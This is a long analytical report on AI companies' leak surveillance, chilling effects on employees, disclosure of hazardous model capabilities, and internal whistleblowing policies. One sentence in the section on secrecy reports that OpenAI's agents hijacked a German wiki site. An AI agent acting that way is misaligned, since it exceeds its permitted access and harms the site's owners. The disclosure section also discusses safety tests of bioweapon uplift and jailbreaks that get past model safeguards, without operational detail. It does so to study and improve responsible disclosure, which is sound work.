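Chatbots raise the same problem for AI companies that Hotmail raised for Microsoft. An employee who would never draft a complaint in her work email might well ask a chatbot to improve it, using a personal account on her employer's own service. There is no public evidence that an AI developer has searched such an account for a leaker, but Microsoft's promise does not bind other companies. AI companies could make the same promise for their employees' personal accounts with little loss of security.

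The reasons for the earlier searches apply less well to AI companies. Apple's surprise launches and HP's boardroom discussions were valuable to those companies, but the public lost nothing when they leaked, whereas stolen model weights could endanger people outside the company. This gives an AI company a stronger case wherever the law weighs an employer's interests against those of its employees. It could more easily show the labour board that a strict rule on weights is necessary. A European court would also probably accept ten days of covert monitoring of someone whom logs connect to missing weights, given that a Spanish supermarket was allowed to secretly film cashiers over missing stock.

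AI developers have a stronger case than Apple for monitoring staff only when they are protecting dangerous material. OpenAI has also advertised for an investigator to protect unreleased hardware, the kind of secret Apple hunts leakers for revealing. A developer that cites bioweapons to justify its monitoring, then uses it to find out who told a blogger about a new device, deserves no more deference than Apple got. The labour board and European courts both ask whether a narrower measure would be enough, so a developer would be wise to keep separate rules, and perhaps separate search powers, for model weights and ordinary business secrets.

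The public also has more to lose from silence at an AI company. If Apple had scared all its employees out of discussing its next phone, customers would have waited a few weeks longer to see it, but an AI developer that silenced its employees might keep a failed safety test from everyone who could act on it. The nearest precedent is Tripp's allegations about Tesla's batteries, and American law gave him very little help.

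The American cases would not stop a developer from searching all the messages on its own systems after each news story, as OpenAI's reported leak-tracing tool could do, except for messages that employees send together with colleagues about working conditions. European courts must consider, among other things, how much the employer reads.

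## Whether monitoring and dismissals silence other employees

Even a lawful search for a leaker can change what other employees are willing to say. A chilling effect occurs when people withhold lawful and useful speech because they fear punishment or exposure. According to Chen's *Book review* (2026) of a book by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, the term became prominent in the 1950s and 1960s, when the US Supreme Court used the idea to strike down overreaching anti-communist laws. Penney thinks four conditions produce the effect: someone is watching, the rules are unclear, the threat is personal, and the person making it has power. He expects the effect to be strongest when the threat is personal.

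### Telling silence from having nothing to say

A safety team may raise no concerns for a month because its members are afraid to, or because they have none. *Reading the Wind*, a study of employees and their leaders, counts employees as silent only when they have something to say and consciously withhold it. To measure a chilling effect, researchers therefore need to know how many people had a concern as well as how many raised one.

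Why employees keep quiet also matters. *I feel I have no voice*, a study of hospital doctors in Ireland, distinguishes people who are afraid of the consequences from people who expect nothing to change. Only silence caused by fear is a chilling effect. Protection from dismissal would do little to encourage an engineer who stays quiet because her manager ignored her last three warnings.

The best evidence from an AI company would be an anonymous survey, run before and after a dismissal, that asked staff whether they had a concern, whether they raised it and, if not, why. Running the same survey at a similar company that had dismissed nobody would help to rule out other causes, such as an alarming new model. Companies have little reason to publish such results, so most of the research is on people outside AI companies.

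### Wikipedia readers and Swiss internet users

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about the US government's internet surveillance. Penney used Wikipedia to test whether these revelations changed what people read. He counted the monthly views of 48 English articles on subjects linked to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb", from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles had more than 81 million views in total, and averaged about 19% fewer views a month after the revelations.

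Readership might have been falling anyway, so Penney fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after June 2013. The gap between them was 995,085 views, about a third of May's total. Two wars in Gaza had sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas, and when he removed that distortion, the drop was just under 25%. The trend also reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 views each month to a loss of about 26,000.

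Everyone heard the news at about the same time, so Penney had no true control group, though he compared the articles with popular ones and with Wikipedia's overall traffic. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that his data covered only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That shift could explain much of the slow decline, but it is a poor explanation for the sudden drop, which is his more convincing result.

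Penney makes a larger claim in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the opening of his 2025 book: that surveillance deterred tens of millions of people. A loss of a million views a month for 14 months would be only 14 million views, many of them by the same readers, so his figure can be right only if people avoided many other pages too. He had also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid these subjects if they knew the government was watching. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the midpoint.

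*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 827 Swiss internet users. Every few days for six weeks, each participant saw a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject. Each time, there was a 70% chance that both would mention the collection of personal data. For example, one article described a new abortion ban in some US states, while the version that mentioned data collection described women deleting period-tracking apps because of the ban.

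After reading articles about data collection, participants were 0.17 points less comfortable sharing an opinion online, on a five-point scale. Their odds of feeling comfortable searching for information fell by 13%. Those who happened to see more of these articles over the six weeks were not consistently less comfortable than the others, but nearly everyone saw a similar number, so an effect would have been hard to detect. The articles raised participants' sense of being watched by only 0.04 points, so some of the discomfort may have arisen because the articles made the subject itself seem more sensitive.

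The Swiss result is good evidence that reminders of surveillance can make people slightly more cautious. The effect on an AI researcher could be larger or smaller, because a researcher has much more to lose than someone reading about a stranger's phone but may also have a much stronger reason to speak.

Other researchers have found that fear does not always reduce speech. Frightened people sometimes hide their identity and keep speaking. In a survey of 504 people in Hong Kong, summarised by Festic and colleagues, opponents of the government were more afraid of the new national security law. They took more care over their privacy, which was associated with more political activity on Facebook.

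### Experiments on monitored workers

Workplace experiments are closer to the situation at AI companies, but they mostly measure work or attitudes rather than whether people report problems. In *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, Kala and Lyons (2025) randomly assigned monitoring to online workers and found no significant average effect on performance. However, output fell when the employer did not use workers' performance to explain why they were monitored or why monitoring was removed. Not knowing why they are being watched may therefore affect people as much as the monitoring itself.

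An AI system that searches employees' messages may bother them more than a human investigator would. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) compared the two kinds of monitoring in four experiments. In the two that asked people to generate ideas, with 157 and 117 participants, people did worse when monitored by an algorithm than by a human. But participants also criticised algorithmic surveillance more, rather than keeping quiet about it. Criticising an experiment is safer than criticising an employer, and the comparison had no unmonitored group, so the results don't show whether monitoring itself makes people quieter.

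The most direct evidence about speaking up at work is also weak. *Big brother is watching you* (Kensbock and Stöckmann, 2021) surveyed 100 employees in industries that digital technology was disrupting. Those who felt more watched were less inclined to learn new things and, partly as a result, less likely to make suggestions. A controlling manager could cause both the feeling of being watched and the reluctance to make suggestions, even if monitoring software had no effect.

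Who can see the records probably matters too. FAU's *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025) describes a study in which 886 people imagined working under electronic monitoring. They felt more anxious about being judged, and felt their privacy was more seriously invaded, when managers could see the data. This gives a company another reason, besides protecting whistleblowers' identities, to keep security logs away from line managers.

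### Why a count of reports can mislead

Many employees keep quiet even at companies with far less security than a frontier developer. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), based on more than 1.2 million responses from employees of 98 companies, found that half of those who witness misconduct don't report it. *Workplace suspicion, knowledge hiding, and silence behavior* cites interviews at an American high-technology company where about half the employees felt uncomfortable speaking up. An AI company whose staff report only half the misconduct they see might therefore frighten them no more than an ordinary employer would.

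Fear of retaliation can't explain all of this. In global surveys published in 2020 and 2023, 46% of people who had reported misconduct said they experienced retaliation, according to Jaeger. That figure is high, though it reflects what people believed had happened to them. But in the United States, the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (2025) found that employees perceived less retaliation than in 2020, yet were less likely to report misconduct they saw. If fear were the main influence, reporting should have become more common.

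Meanwhile, companies are receiving more reports. NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026) gives a record median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, nearly 5% above the previous record. NAVEX sells reporting systems, and its figures come from its own database. Both trends could be real. Suppose 100 employees see misconduct one year and 60 report it, and the next year 200 see it and 80 report it. The number of reports would rise by a third, while the share of witnesses who report would fall from 60% to 40%.

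A large number of internal reports can be a good sign. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, examined nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms. In their earlier summary of the research, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), they argue that more reports do not necessarily mean more problems, and that a high number indicates managers are trying to deal with problems before they turn into lawsuits.

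Good management could partly explain the link, since a well-run firm may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Still, a frontier developer with 3,000 employees would receive about 50 reports a year at NAVEX's median rate, and its directors should probably worry more if it received two than if it received 80.

### What AI companies' staff have said

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, wrote in a letter that the communications around their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They know these colleagues, but they are hardly neutral, and their letter does not describe anyone who withheld a warning. They also wrote that after such sudden dismissals, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Forlini quotes Wang's blunter statement that people who raise concerns or work closely with outside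 safety groups "could be next".

The dismissals fit Penney's four conditions well. OpenAI reportedly searches staff messages for leaks, it has not said publicly which rules the three broke, colleagues knew the people it dismissed, and it has power over everyone's job. The dismissals therefore seem likely to have some chilling effect, even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three. Colleagues who cannot see the evidence have to guess which conduct led to the dismissals, and a careful person will avoid anything similar, even if it is permitted.

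Many AI employees spoke publicly before October. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* petition. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that in February an OpenAI employee, Hieu Pham, wrote on X that he finally felt "the existential threat that AI is posing", and that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic announced they were leaving. But a general warning about AI reveals no company secrets, so an employee willing to give one may still be afraid to say that her employer skipped a test.

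Criticising the company itself seems to feel riskier. In October 2025 Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly objected to its subpoenas to non-profit critics and said he might be risking his career by doing so. OpenAI kept him on, and he became its "chief futurist" after it disbanded the team he led. His case is evidence that an OpenAI employee could criticise the company and keep his job, but also that a senior employee was unsure he could.

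Some silence at AI companies comes from control over publication, which requires no monitoring of employees. In 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about AI's risks. He told Fortune (2024) that the communications and lobbying departments increasingly influenced what was considered appropriate to publish. In December 2025, four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become more guarded about research on AI's economic harms, and at least two researchers had quit, according to AIWI. Such resignations are among the few visible signs of suppressed work, but they don't show how many researchers stayed and chose less contentious subjects.

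Some employees may also stay quiet because they expect nothing to happen. Nobody who answered AIWI's survey was confident that the government would act on their concerns.

### Thirty anonymous cases

AIWI says its 30 anonymous cases from a single year, 16 of them related to AI safety, outnumber all the named cases it documented over nearly a decade. That may be partly because reporters' interest in AI grew enormously over that decade, and because business journalists often let sources stay anonymous even when the story is harmless.

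The safety category is loose. It includes a story about slow progress on OpenAI's Stargate data centres, and in at least three of the cases some or all of the sources were current or former government officials. One of the clearest cases is from April 2025, when eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days.

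Those eight people spoke, but they evidently did not want to be named. The number of people who speak anonymously depends on both willingness to speak and fear of exposure, so it can rise or fall as fear increases. The table uses invented numbers for 40 employees who each know something the public should hear.

| Fear of being named | Speak by name | Speak anonymously | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
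| Low | 12 | 6 | 22 |
| Moderate | 4 | 14 | 22 |
| High | 1 | 6 | 33 |

When fear rises from low to moderate, anonymous disclosures more than double, but the total number of people who speak up stays the same. When fear rises further, anonymous disclosures fall back to six, where they started, while the number of people who stay silent has increased by half. Someone who counted only anonymous disclosures could not tell the company with the least fear from the one with the most. The ratio of anonymous to named disclosures is more informative, but it also depends on other things, such as whether lawyers are advising sources to stay anonymous.

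AIWI's count also ends in February 2026, so it cannot show the effect of the October dismissals. A drop in later counts could mean that OpenAI's staff had become too frightened to talk to reporters or had found a better way to raise concerns.

### The argument that leaks silence people too

Companies can reply that leakers also make their colleagues less open. Executives who expect their words to be leaked to the press write fewer memos, give blander answers and invite fewer people to meetings. Researchers may stop sharing tentative ideas, including worries that a model is dangerous, because early guesses can look foolish or alarming in print.

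There is some direct evidence of such silencing at Meta. Before the early 2025 staff meeting at which Mark Zuckerberg complained about leaks, the company reportedly told employees it would skip questions likely to be unproductive if they leaked. Employees who had leaked nothing therefore also lost the chance to hear answers to those questions.

Better evidence comes from the committee that sets US interest rates. In 1993 its members learned that the Federal Reserve had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the committee then agreed to publish them after five years. The economists Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later found that newer members came better prepared, with more statistics, but followed the chairman more closely in debate. The risk of being published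 the next day probably changes what people say more than publication after five years does.

Leaks can also damage safety work, a point Korbak and colleagues made about The Information's article on OpenAI's Astra model. Companies will be slow to admit weaknesses to competitors if they expect the press to report them.

OpenAI's limits on who can join each project are weaker evidence for the companies' argument, because they were reportedly a response to suspected copying by DeepSeek, not to press stories. It is also hard to blame leakers alone for suspicion among colleagues, because leak investigations give people another reason to distrust each other.

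The argument is strongest for unfinished discussions, where people need room to suggest bad ideas and change their minds. It is much weaker for a completed safety test, because the people who ran it have already written up their conclusions for others to use. A company could fairly limit drafts and debates to a small group while letting most of its staff read the finished results.

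## Reporting a dangerous AI capability without spreading the danger

Some results are too dangerous to share even with most of a company's staff. If testers find that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the most convincing evidence is the model's answers, which are also what an attacker would want. Details that could help someone cause serious harm if they spread are called hazardous information. Officials may not believe an employee's warning without these details, but including them may contribute to the harm she wants to prevent.

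### Four kinds of content

Someone warning of a danger can say that it exists, say how serious it is, prove it, or give others the means to reproduce it. Suppose a tester at a large developer in San Francisco finds that an unreleased model gives serious help with making a biological weapon. If she writes "our next model can help people make a biological weapon", she has said only that the danger exists.

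She can show how serious the capability is by describing her test. In an invented example, 24 volunteers without specialist training each wrote a plan, 12 with the model's help and 12 with only the internet. Experts who didn't know which plans had used the model judged nine of the 12 model-assisted plans workable, and two of the others. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its users' favour would occur by chance only about six times in 1,000. An official could learn a great deal from these results, while an attacker would learn that the model is worth stealing but nothing about how to make a weapon.

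Anyone can make up figures, so an official may want proof, such as the experts' marks and the plans they read. Others could reproduce the danger using the questions that got past the model's safeguards and the answers it gave. The plans contain some of those answers, so in this case the best proof includes some of the dangerous material.

In cryptography, it is sometimes easier to report a dangerous capability without spreading it. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that a complete attack is very easy to verify, because its discoverer can send the code and let anyone check that it recovers secret keys. If the discoverer keeps the code private, a sceptic could create a new key pair, publish only the public key and ask for a message signed with the secret key. A correct signature would show that the attack works without revealing how. Neither test works for a discovery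 that makes an attack a million times faster but still too slow to run. Checking such a result may take a formal proof, and often human experts to confirm that it proves the right statement.

Nobody should make a biological weapon to test whether a model's instructions work, so an expert has to read the model's answers or question the model. The tester doesn't have to take the answers out of the building, which also spares her the legal risk of copying files. She could calculate a hash of the transcript, a short string of characters that would be different if even one letter of the file were changed. She then gives a regulator the hash, the file's title and its date. If the regulator later gets the file from the company and calculates the same hash, it is the file she saw. The hash is of little use if the company has deleted the file.

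### What each recipient needs

The table shows what five recipients would usually need before they could act on her warning.

| Recipient | Existence and seriousness | Proof | Means to reproduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Yes | Only where to find it, since directors can order managers to produce it | No |
| Regulator | Yes | Enough to justify demanding the company's records | Rarely, and then only for its specialists |
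| Legislator | Yes | Confirmation from an expert they trust | No |
| Outside evaluator | Yes | Yes, or access to the model to run its own test | Sometimes |
| Journalist | Yes | A second witness, or a document with the details removed | No |

Only an outside evaluator regularly has a good reason to see how a dangerous result was produced, because its job is to find out whether the result is real. Even then, it could test the model on the company's premises without taking any material away. However, California's whistleblower statutes would not protect an employee for telling an evaluator.

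### Disclosure of software flaws

Software companies have long dealt with a similar problem through coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a security flaw tells the maker privately, usually with code that demonstrates it, and the maker has time to fix the flaw before the details come out. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. In 2025 it also began announcing, about a week after each report, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire, so that customers learn early that a flaw exists without attackers getting the details.

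Without a deadline, a maker can leave a flaw unfixed for years. An AI company's own tester has no equivalent deadline. Her managers already know about the danger, and her complaint may be that they plan to release the model anyway. Even outsiders who find ways around a model's safeguards have no safe and reliable way to tell the company, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

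*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a clearinghouse through which developers, government agencies and other companies could share early warnings about dangerous capabilities. IAPS's *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security* suggests that Congress fund the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, to run such a clearinghouse, and that Congress require developers to report their test results. This would help most when a company is willing to report honestly. An employee who thinks the company has played down a result would need a separate way to report it.

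### The cryptography warning of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement, which Anthropic (2026) published, gives a rough idea of how serious the weaknesses are. It says they are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had told the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when".

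Outsiders had to rely on people who had seen more to confirm the discoveries. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had referred to them on 2 December. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects other reactions, including British officials' confirmation that the discovery was real. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and couldn't give all the details, but he told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main families in use. So when the companies later didn't say which algorithms were weak, they may have concealed less than it appears.

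Anthropic had made a different choice in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. It is reasonable to publish attacks like these while withholding attacks on widely used systems.

But withholding the evidence in December did harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that conflicting warnings left even security experts struggling to judge the threat, and that cryptocurrencies plunged. The delay before the announcement may have done more harm. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the government had been discussing the matter privately since the summer. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read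 later. An organisation that would have changed its cryptography in September if it had known may have sent three more months of messages that someone will eventually decrypt.

The companies made these choices with the government, without dissenting employees. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this line of work and that it is unclear whether all of them did. An employee who knew that her company had ignored the request could say so publicly without revealing any mathematics. California's whistleblower statutes would not protect her for telling a newspaper, even though her warning would not help a codebreaker.

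### The hydrogen bomb article

The best-known American dispute over publishing hazardous information began in February 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, asked the Department of Energy to check an article for accuracy. In it, Howard Morland, a freelance writer, explained how a hydrogen bomb works, using what he said were unclassified sources. The department replied that parts were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

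In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren blocked a magazine from publishing Howard Morland's article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industry and skilled scientists, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work. He saw "no plausible reason why the public needs to know the technical details" to debate nuclear policy. The editors wanted to show that official secrecy did not work, and without the details, readers would have had to take Morland's word that an outsider could work out the secret.

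Warren proposed that five mediators with security clearance, including weapons scientists and people from the media, try to agree on what to delete from the article. This approach would suit many AI disputes. The magazine's editors refused because they considered press freedom non-negotiable, according to Papers Past's *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*. The idea came from a brief by the Federation of American Scientists, which predicted similar conflicts over other technologies, such as genetic engineering.

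The order also restricted what the editors could say about the case. In a recording from MPR (1979), the editor Erwin Knoll says he could not discuss the article's contents or confirm or deny what others had published. In June, Warren refused to lift the ban even though the government had mistakenly put two secret reports on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed all three of the bomb's key concepts.

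The government also classified a letter in which physicists had listed published sources for the secret, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. Newspapers printed it anyway. After another newspaper published a letter revealing the secret, the government gave up, and the magazine ran the article in November. The ban lasted six months and 19 days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*.

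Warren was probably right that people could debate nuclear weapons without a design. But the officials who protected the design also tried to suppress a list of public sources. The list was embarrassing mainly because it showed that their secret was already public.

### When a warning could break the law

The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapon design no matter who produces it. Goodale (1979) explained in *'Born Classified'* that, under this theory, the government did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or taken it from the government. If an AI model worked out a correct design from public physics, its answer could be secret as soon as it was produced. A tester who sent that answer to a reporter could be committing a crime if she had reason to believe it would harm the United States or help a foreign country.

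Biology has no equivalent rule. Under President Obama's 2009 order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. A company's own test results are therefore not classified merely because they are alarming, but an agency's assessment of them can be. A tester with a security clearance who reads that assessment may have to keep quiet about it. A separate criminal law forbids giving classified information about government codes to unauthorised people. SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, but a state law can't authorise anyone to give that office federal secrets.

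Export rules can also restrict an honest warning, because they cover some technical information as well as goods, including some of what is needed to produce certain pathogens. Showing such information to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. An employee might therefore need a licence to show a foreign evaluator a transcript containing such information. She might not need one to send the same transcript to a newspaper, though that would be far more dangerous, because the Commerce Department's rules generally exempt unclassified information submitted for publication. These rules are much less likely to apply if she reports only that the danger exists and how serious it is.

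### The classified channel

*Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024) describes how US intelligence employees and contractors can legally report wrongdoing that involves secrets. They take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. The inspector general has 14 days to report a credible complaint to the head of the agency, who has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the whistleblower may go to the committees directly, but must follow the agency head's instructions on protecting secrets. The law does not protect anyone who gives classified information to the media.

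A whistleblower complaint filed in May 2025 shows how those instructions can delay a report. It reportedly accused Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, of wrongdoing. Mediaite's *Tulsi Gabbard Accused of Stonewalling Classified Whistleblower Complaint* relays a report that even the whistleblower's lawyer was not allowed to see it. The inspector general's office asked at least monthly how to send it to Congress securely, according to KRDO, and officials blamed the delay partly on its complex classification. Congressional leaders received it on 2 February 2026, about nine months after it was filed, according to a letter published by Senator Warner's office (2026).

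Gabbard said she acted immediately after learning in December that she had to provide instructions, according to FIPA's *Gabbard's office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress*. The inspector general had also found that one of the two allegations did not appear credible and could not assess the other. But according to The Debrief's *Whistleblower complaint shakes intelligence community amid allegations of wrongdoing*, the law set no deadline for the instructions. They also had to come from Gabbard, the official the complaint accused.

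Few AI employees could use this channel. The 1998 US law covers employees of intelligence agencies' contractors, which may include some AI companies. But an urgent concern must usually relate to a government intelligence activity, and a commercial model's ability to help with biological weapons is not one. Employees who do qualify may also doubt that inspectors general are independent, since President Trump has fired nearly 20 of them across the government, according to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026).

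### Who could assess a report in late 2026

VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the most capable models. He reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models before release. If so, the government can act on a secret warning without any public process. The NSA can store secrets, but it is best known for its expertise in codes and would probably need help to judge a biological plan. Wagner (2026) reports in *Watchdog* that a watchdog has also found that the agency's own secrecy agreements do not comply with whistleblower law.

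The AI companies also reported their progress in cryptography to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests models. Its responsibilities include biological and chemical risks, so it may be a better place for the San Francisco tester's report, though there is no public information on whether it could handle a complaint from an employee whose company disagrees with her. The FBI has specialists in weapons of mass destruction at its field offices. They would know what to do about a person planning an attack, but they are less familiar with the problem of a model that might help such a person.

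Reports to California's attorney general have the clearest legal protection, but the AI expert the office is hiring may know little about viruses. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for biological risks, but California's statutes probably protect reports to it no better than reports to the EU's AI Office. The Federation of American Scientists, in an undated proposal for an early-warning system, complains that nobody in the US government is clearly responsible for responding to particular AI threats.

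The tester's safest course is probably to report in stages. She could tell the attorney general that the danger exists, give the test figures and the hash, and say which records to demand, while leaving out the questions and answers. The office could then ask federal biologists to examine the transcript somewhere secure. This only works if the officials act before the release date, which she can't force them to do.

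Her position would be even harder if she thought the government was helping to keep a danger quiet. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House task force on AI adopted its charter in October. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, succeeded Gabbard as director of national intelligence. He also oversees the NSA, and his office can control how classified complaints reach Congress. Six AI companies signed a safety accord with Trump in September, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its controls and audits as voluntary.

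### When danger is an excuse for secrecy

A company may be right that a disclosure would be dangerous and still be hiding something embarrassing. It helps to ask which of the four kinds of content the danger applies to. OpenAI could reasonably have withheld the method its agents used to hijack a German wiki site, but the method's danger was a poor reason to keep quiet about the hijacking for months. Danger also doesn't explain why a company would hide the date on which managers learned of a test result, unless the date would help an attacker.

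Sometimes it is also dangerous to reveal only that a capability exists. Scientists who learn that a rival has found a weakness in a cipher know that looking for it is worth their time, even if they don't know the method. This was probably the best argument for the months of silence over cryptography, given officials' fear that China might steal the work. The argument is weaker if others are close to the same discovery, as the companies suggested when they noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

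Outsiders can test a company's claim without seeing the secret if someone independent of the company has seen it and the secrecy has an end date. British officials' confirmation of the cryptographic weaknesses helps because they are independent of the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own vulnerable cryptography in the first half of 2027, but have set no date for publishing their methods. They might reasonably wait longer to publish, because hospitals and banks will need more time to switch. Aspen Digital argues that a system for giving selected organisations early access to powerful models can have public rules while the technical details stay private. Companies could likewise publish rules for withholding dangerous results, stating in advance who reviews each decision and how soon they must review it again.

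## Internal reporting channels at AI companies

An internal reporting channel is a company's own route for employees to raise concerns, by name or anonymously. One of the best arguments for having one is that an employee who reports a dangerous test result can include the dangerous details, because the company already has them. Whether she can rely on the channel depends on who reads her report, what they are required to do about it, and whether her managers can work out that she wrote it.

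### What the companies publish

Of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published a whistleblowing policy. OpenAI (2026) issued its current version on 12 January. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) points out that Anthropic's policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's plan for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic handles other misconduct under an internal policy it has not released. Google DeepMind's staff follow Google's public code of conduct for all employees. Meta (2026) lists its reporting routes in a similar code but keeps its full whistleblower policy private.

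The table compares these four companies. The entries on Anthropic's deadlines, appeals and outside reporting come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Staff, contractors and anyone else providing services | Staff and directors, and apparently research partners | Staff, temporary workers, vendors and contractors | Staff, and contingent workers through their own employer |
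| Subjects | Misconduct and AI safety | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Breaches of the law, the code or company policy | Breaches of the law, the code or company policy |
| To whom | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal, Security or a hotline | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer | Managers, HR, the ethics team or a helpline | Managers, Legal, Compliance, Employee Relations, Internal Audit or a hotline |
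| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the reporter must check back for questions | Yes |
| Who investigates | Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or its lawyers | Apparently the Responsible Scaling Officer | Not published for safety concerns | Compliance and Legal oversee reports |
| Deadlines | For misconduct only | None | None published | None published |
| Appeal | None | None | None published | None published |
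| Going outside | Staff may go to any authority, but to the press only where EU law allows | Staff may go to authorities, with no protection for going to the press | Staff may report breaches of law to a government agency | Unclear from public documents |

All four forbid retaliation. But employees usually can't enforce an internal policy in court unless the company expressly says they can, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), and at-will contracts often rule out such rights.

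xAI is missing from the table because it has published no policy. Its explanation in Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025) was that the policy "only applies to xAI employees". In a later survey that year, Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI answered that its policy covers only breaches of the law. Staff could report to a manager, Legal, HR or a regulator, and could do so anonymously. xAI set no deadlines and listed no specific forms of retaliation that it forbids. It didn't answer the 2026 survey, so even this may be out of date.

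### OpenAI's separate route for AI safety

OpenAI treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Someone who reports misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, should hear back within two business days and get an update within 30 days. An investigator gathers documents and interviews people to decide whether anyone broke a rule. For some kinds of complaint, OpenAI may also contact the person who made the report 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask about retaliation.

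When someone reports an AI safety concern at OpenAI, the Compliance team reviews it with experts, may pass it to senior executives or the board's Safety and Security Committee, and tells the reporter when the review is finished. OpenAI sets no deadline for the review and does not consider it a formal investigation. The aim is to check that the right people are making the decision with enough information.

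Suppose an engineer reports that OpenAI is about to release a model after skipping a test. If Compliance finds that the company's safety advisers knew this and approved the release anyway, it can close the matter without deciding whether the release is safe. This is reasonable for many disagreements, since a company can't reconsider a launch every time an engineer objects. But her complaint may be that the advisers made a bad decision, and closing the matter leaves that unanswered. She might do better to report an intentional breach of safety policy, which counts as misconduct and gets a proper investigation.

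OpenAI also lists media leaks as misconduct, along with taking documents outside its systems "unless protected by law". An engineer who copies a test report to her home computer to write to the hotline from there may therefore have committed misconduct that can itself be reported to the hotline.

### Who reads the report

A channel works badly if the report goes to the person it criticises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (co-founder Jared Kaplan in December 2025) probably understands the scaling policy as well as anyone, but also helps carry it out, so many reports of a breach will be at least partly about the officer's own work. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two other routes for staff to raise safety matters: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of Anthropic's services and a general forum for suggestions.

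Meta was still writing a procedure for reporting AI risks when it answered the 2026 survey. Staff will be able to report breaches of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. Every report will go to an internal governance group, the director of alignment and risk, and the Chief AI Officer. The Chief AI Officer leads the work on Meta's models and would have more to lose than almost anyone if a report delayed a model.

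Google has the clearest route for bypassing its top managers. Employees can complain about alleged misconduct by the chief executive, his direct reports or senior vice presidents to the audit committee of Alphabet's board, anonymously if they choose. They must send the complaint by post, which is slow but leaves no record on a work laptop. A reckless product launch may not count as misconduct.

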